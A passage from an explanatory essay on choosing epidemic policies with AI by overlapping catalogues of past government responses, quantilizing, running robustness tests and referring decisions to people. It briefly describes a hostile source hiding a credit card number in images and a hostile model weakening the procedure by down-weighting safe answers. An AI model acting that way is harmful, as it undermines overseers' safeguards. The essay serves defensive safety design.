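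They also tested a variant on three sources of images, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures. A mixture of the three sources would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. The variant returned none in 30 trials, although it gave no answer in 37% of them when it had one attempt. With four attempts, it always answered. The test was deliberately easy, because the hostile source gave its own pictures a probability of 100% and all others zero. Seeing no failures in 30 trials is also still consistent with a failure rate of up to 12%.

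### What the overlap gives up

Taking the overlap discards every policy that appears in only one catalogue. In the table, this removes sealed cities, perhaps rightly, but also paid leave, which may be the best measure of all. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because a lone "genius" model could also be the malicious one. The case for accepting it is weaker with governments, since builders can investigate why only one tradition tried a policy.

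Detailed packages can make the overlap very small. Suppose a package consists of ten separate measures, and that for each measure both catalogues make the same choice 80% of the time and otherwise each makes a choice the other never makes. Z is then 0.8^10, or about 11%, and the ceiling rises to 9.3%, which is worse than the equal mixture's. At Z = 0, the catalogues have nothing in common, so the overlap does not exist. Describing packages more broadly increases Z, but it can also hide dangerous differences. For example, both catalogues might contain "close borders" even though only one of them let food through.

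The method also lets whoever controls one catalogue veto any policy. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) notes that a hostile model can weaken the procedure by giving safe answers very low probabilities. An official could similarly keep school closures out of the overlap by removing them all from one catalogue. With three or more catalogues, builders can reduce this power by averaging the two lowest probabilities for each policy instead of taking only the lowest. The result lies between an overlap and a mixture, and its ceiling depends on the average risk of the two safest catalogues.

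Builders can also skip the rescaling by Z. The AI would then draw from the overlap with probability Z and refer the decision to people the rest of the time. In the example, it would refer half of its decisions, and the ceiling on disasters from its own choices would fall from 2% to 1%. Cohen and colleagues' imitator, which asks for help, uses the lowest probabilities in the same way. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* treats refusals as a defect and proposes a version that always answers. Always answering may suit a chatbot, but a government has ministers and a parliament who can make the decisions the AI refers.

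### Drawing from the top tenth

The AI now quantilizes the overlap with q at 0.1. Its proxy goal might combine forecast deaths and lost output over two years.

The forecasts should be for the country that will use the package. *Why Similar Policies Resulted In Different COVID-19 Outcomes* (Lim, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that deaths per person varied more than a hundredfold between countries in the first two years of COVID-19, although most took similar measures. Policy strictness, national income and population age explained only a small part of the difference. A package's past death toll in one country is therefore a poor guide to how it would work in another.

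A quantilizer only needs to rank the packages correctly, which is easier than forecasting exact numbers. *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (2023) compared several teams' forecasts of the effects of different reopening plans for a mid-sized US county. The 17 models predicted outbreaks of different sizes but mostly ranked the plans in the same order.

Having the AI take the top-ranked package instead of drawing at random would remove the guarantee. If that package had a probability of 1 in 2,000, choosing it every time would make it 2,000 times as likely. Ministers might still want this in an emergency, when a random draw may seem irresponsible. Adding a penalty for unusual choices does not solve the problem. Carey shows that when the possible actions form a continuum, a rule that always picks one best action can lose without limit, even if it also rewards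 imitation.

Before the draw, the builders should check which governments supplied the top tenth. Suppose four island states hold 70% of its weight, split equally, and fifteen other governments hold 2% each. By Kish's formula, this is equivalent to about eight equally weighted governments, or only about two if the islands copied one another. Such concentration is a sign of failure when the leading governments share an advantage that the user lacks. For example, an island can close its borders much more easily than a country with long land frontiers, so the builders should check whether the forecasts allow for this.

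### Leaving out cases

The builders should next remove one government at a time, with all of its packages, and repeat the calculation, then do the same for each region and period. The test fails if any single removal moves the ceiling across the legislature's limit or replaces most of the top tenth.

The example fails because whether the mixture is acceptable depends on one short-lived state that had a disaster. If that state supplied only one package and the builders remove it, the broad catalogue's disaster rate falls from 1% to 0.4%, and the equal mixture's ceiling falls from 5.5% to 2.5%. The overlap also fails, because its ceiling depends on the only disaster among the democracies. Without that case, the ceiling falls to zero, which is not credible.

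After a failure of this kind, the builders should investigate the case rather than delete it, and look for others like it. The result depends on whether the case was a rare exception or whether many like it went unrecorded.

Removing one case at a time can miss a result that depends on two or three cases together. Testing every set of five from 2,300 packages would take about 530 trillion calculations. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) gives a quick way to estimate which small group of cases would change a result most. It found that removing less than 1% of the data could reverse some findings of well-known economic studies, even when the usual measures of uncertainty were small.

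Removing a period tests for a different weakness, reliance on a single event. If most recent packages date from 2020 to 2022, they record how governments reacted to COVID-19 while watching one another. If the catalogue gives very different answers without those years, its original answers mostly reflect the pandemic.

### Multiverse analysis

The builders made several choices that other competent people would have made differently. A multiverse analysis repeats the calculation under every defensible combination of such choices and reports all the results. Steegen and colleagues introduced the term in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016), which re-examined a published claim that fertility affects religiosity differently in single women and women in relationships. They found 120 reasonable ways to prepare the data from the first of the original studies, and only 7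 produced a statistically significant result.

In the epidemic example, suppose four choices are open to dispute, each with two options, which makes 16 combinations. The builders could weight democratic packages equally or by population, and could correct for lost records or not. They could accept the number of disasters the autocracies reported or assume that half went unreported. They could give the broad catalogue 10% or 50% of the mixture.

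| Weight of the broad catalogue | Range of the mixture's ceiling | Combinations within the 3% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% to 2.1% | 8 of 8 |
| 50% | 4.3% to 6.5% | 0 of 8 |

The three statistical disputes hardly affect the result here. It depends almost entirely on how much influence to give autocracies and older governments, so the builders should return that question to the legislature instead of settling it themselves. The overlap doesn't depend on the answer because it uses no weights between catalogues. If Z stays at 0.5, the overlap's ceiling is between 1.3% and 2% under all the other choices.

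A multiverse analysis can mislead if it includes bad options or mixes different questions. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to list their options and the reasons for them in advance, and to exclude combinations that make no sense. It also distinguishes choices that are merely defensible from equivalent choices, which measure the same thing. For example, weighting by population measures how many people lived under a policy, while weighting each government equally measures how common the policy was. Both are defensible, but they aren't equivalent, so averaging their results would answer neither question.

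The AI's ranking of policies needs the same test. *Epidemic outcomes following government responses to COVID-19* (Bendavid and Patel, 2024) reports results from 99,736 models, built from daily data on 16 kinds of government response in 181 countries. Outcomes improved after stricter measures in 42% of the models, and there was no clear overall pattern. This is weak evidence that the measures did nothing, because governments tend to tighten rules when infections are rising, which can make a useful rule look harmful, and because the 42% figure counts bad models equally with good ones. The results do show that an AI could rank policies very differently depending on how its builders analysed international data.

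The builders can measure how far the rankings from different analyses agree by comparing their top tenths. Two unrelated rankings would share about 10% of their top tenth by chance. If the measured overlap is close to that, the ranking contains almost no information, and an AI choosing from the top tenth would accept up to ten times the reference's risk for no benefit. In that case, the AI should imitate the reference distribution or leave the choice to people.

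### Hiding known disasters

The builders should also test whether the AI would have chosen policies that ended badly. In November 1918, New Zealand's administration in Western Samoa let a ship carrying influenza land its passengers, and about a fifth of the population died. American Samoa imposed a quarantine and had no influenza deaths. To test the AI on this case, the builders would remove Western Samoa's outcome from the data, give the AI only what the administrators knew at the time, and see whether allowing the landing ranked in the top tenth.

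If the ranking were unrelated to danger, an average of 0.6 of the six disasters in the example would fall in the top tenth. Three or more would fall there only about 1.6% of the time, so finding that many would be strong evidence that the proxy goal favours dangerous policies. Finding none would be only weak evidence that it doesn't, because that would happen 53% of the time by chance.

This test is easy to spoil. A forecasting model's modern training text probably includes accounts of Samoa, so the model can still draw on the outcome after it is removed from the catalogue. The builders should also hide closely related cases, or the AI could learn the answer from them. People who know about a disaster can write a list of forbidden acts that happens to cover it, so somebody who has not seen the hidden cases should write the list.

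### When people should decide

The legislature should decide before the epidemic which results would require the AI to refer the decision to someone else. In this example, the overlap's ceiling is 1%/Z, so the AI should refer the decision whenever Z is below one-third, because the ceiling then exceeds the 3% limit. It should also do so if the ceiling fails any of the leave-out tests, if defensible analyses produce mostly different top tenths, or if hidden disasters rank highly more often than chance would explain. The same applies if the situation has no real precedent, such as an engineered virus that spreads for months without symptoms.

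Under these rules, the AI in the example should not choose the response. The overlap's estimated ceiling of 2% is within the limit, but that estimate depends on one disaster among the democracies. If the democratic disaster rate were 2.3%, which is consistent with the record, the broad catalogue would be the safer of the two, and with its estimated rate of 1%, the ceiling would be 20%. The AI could still forecast the effects of packages that ministers are considering, or make smaller decisions that officials can quickly reverse, such as where to send mobile testing teams.

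Referral is also risky, because an epidemic continues while people deliberate. If infections double every three days, they multiply about 25 times in two weeks. The legislature should therefore name the people who will decide, give them a deadline and agree on temporary measures to apply until then. The deciders should see where the catalogues disagree and which test failed, rather than a single recommendation, which they would be more likely to approve without much thought.

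Officials must also not keep redrawing until they get a package they like. Choosing among five draws can make any package up to five times as likely, which raises a 2% ceiling to 10%. The same problem arises when builders adjust the catalogue after each failed test until it passes. They should record every attempt and hold back some known disasters for a final test that they run only once.
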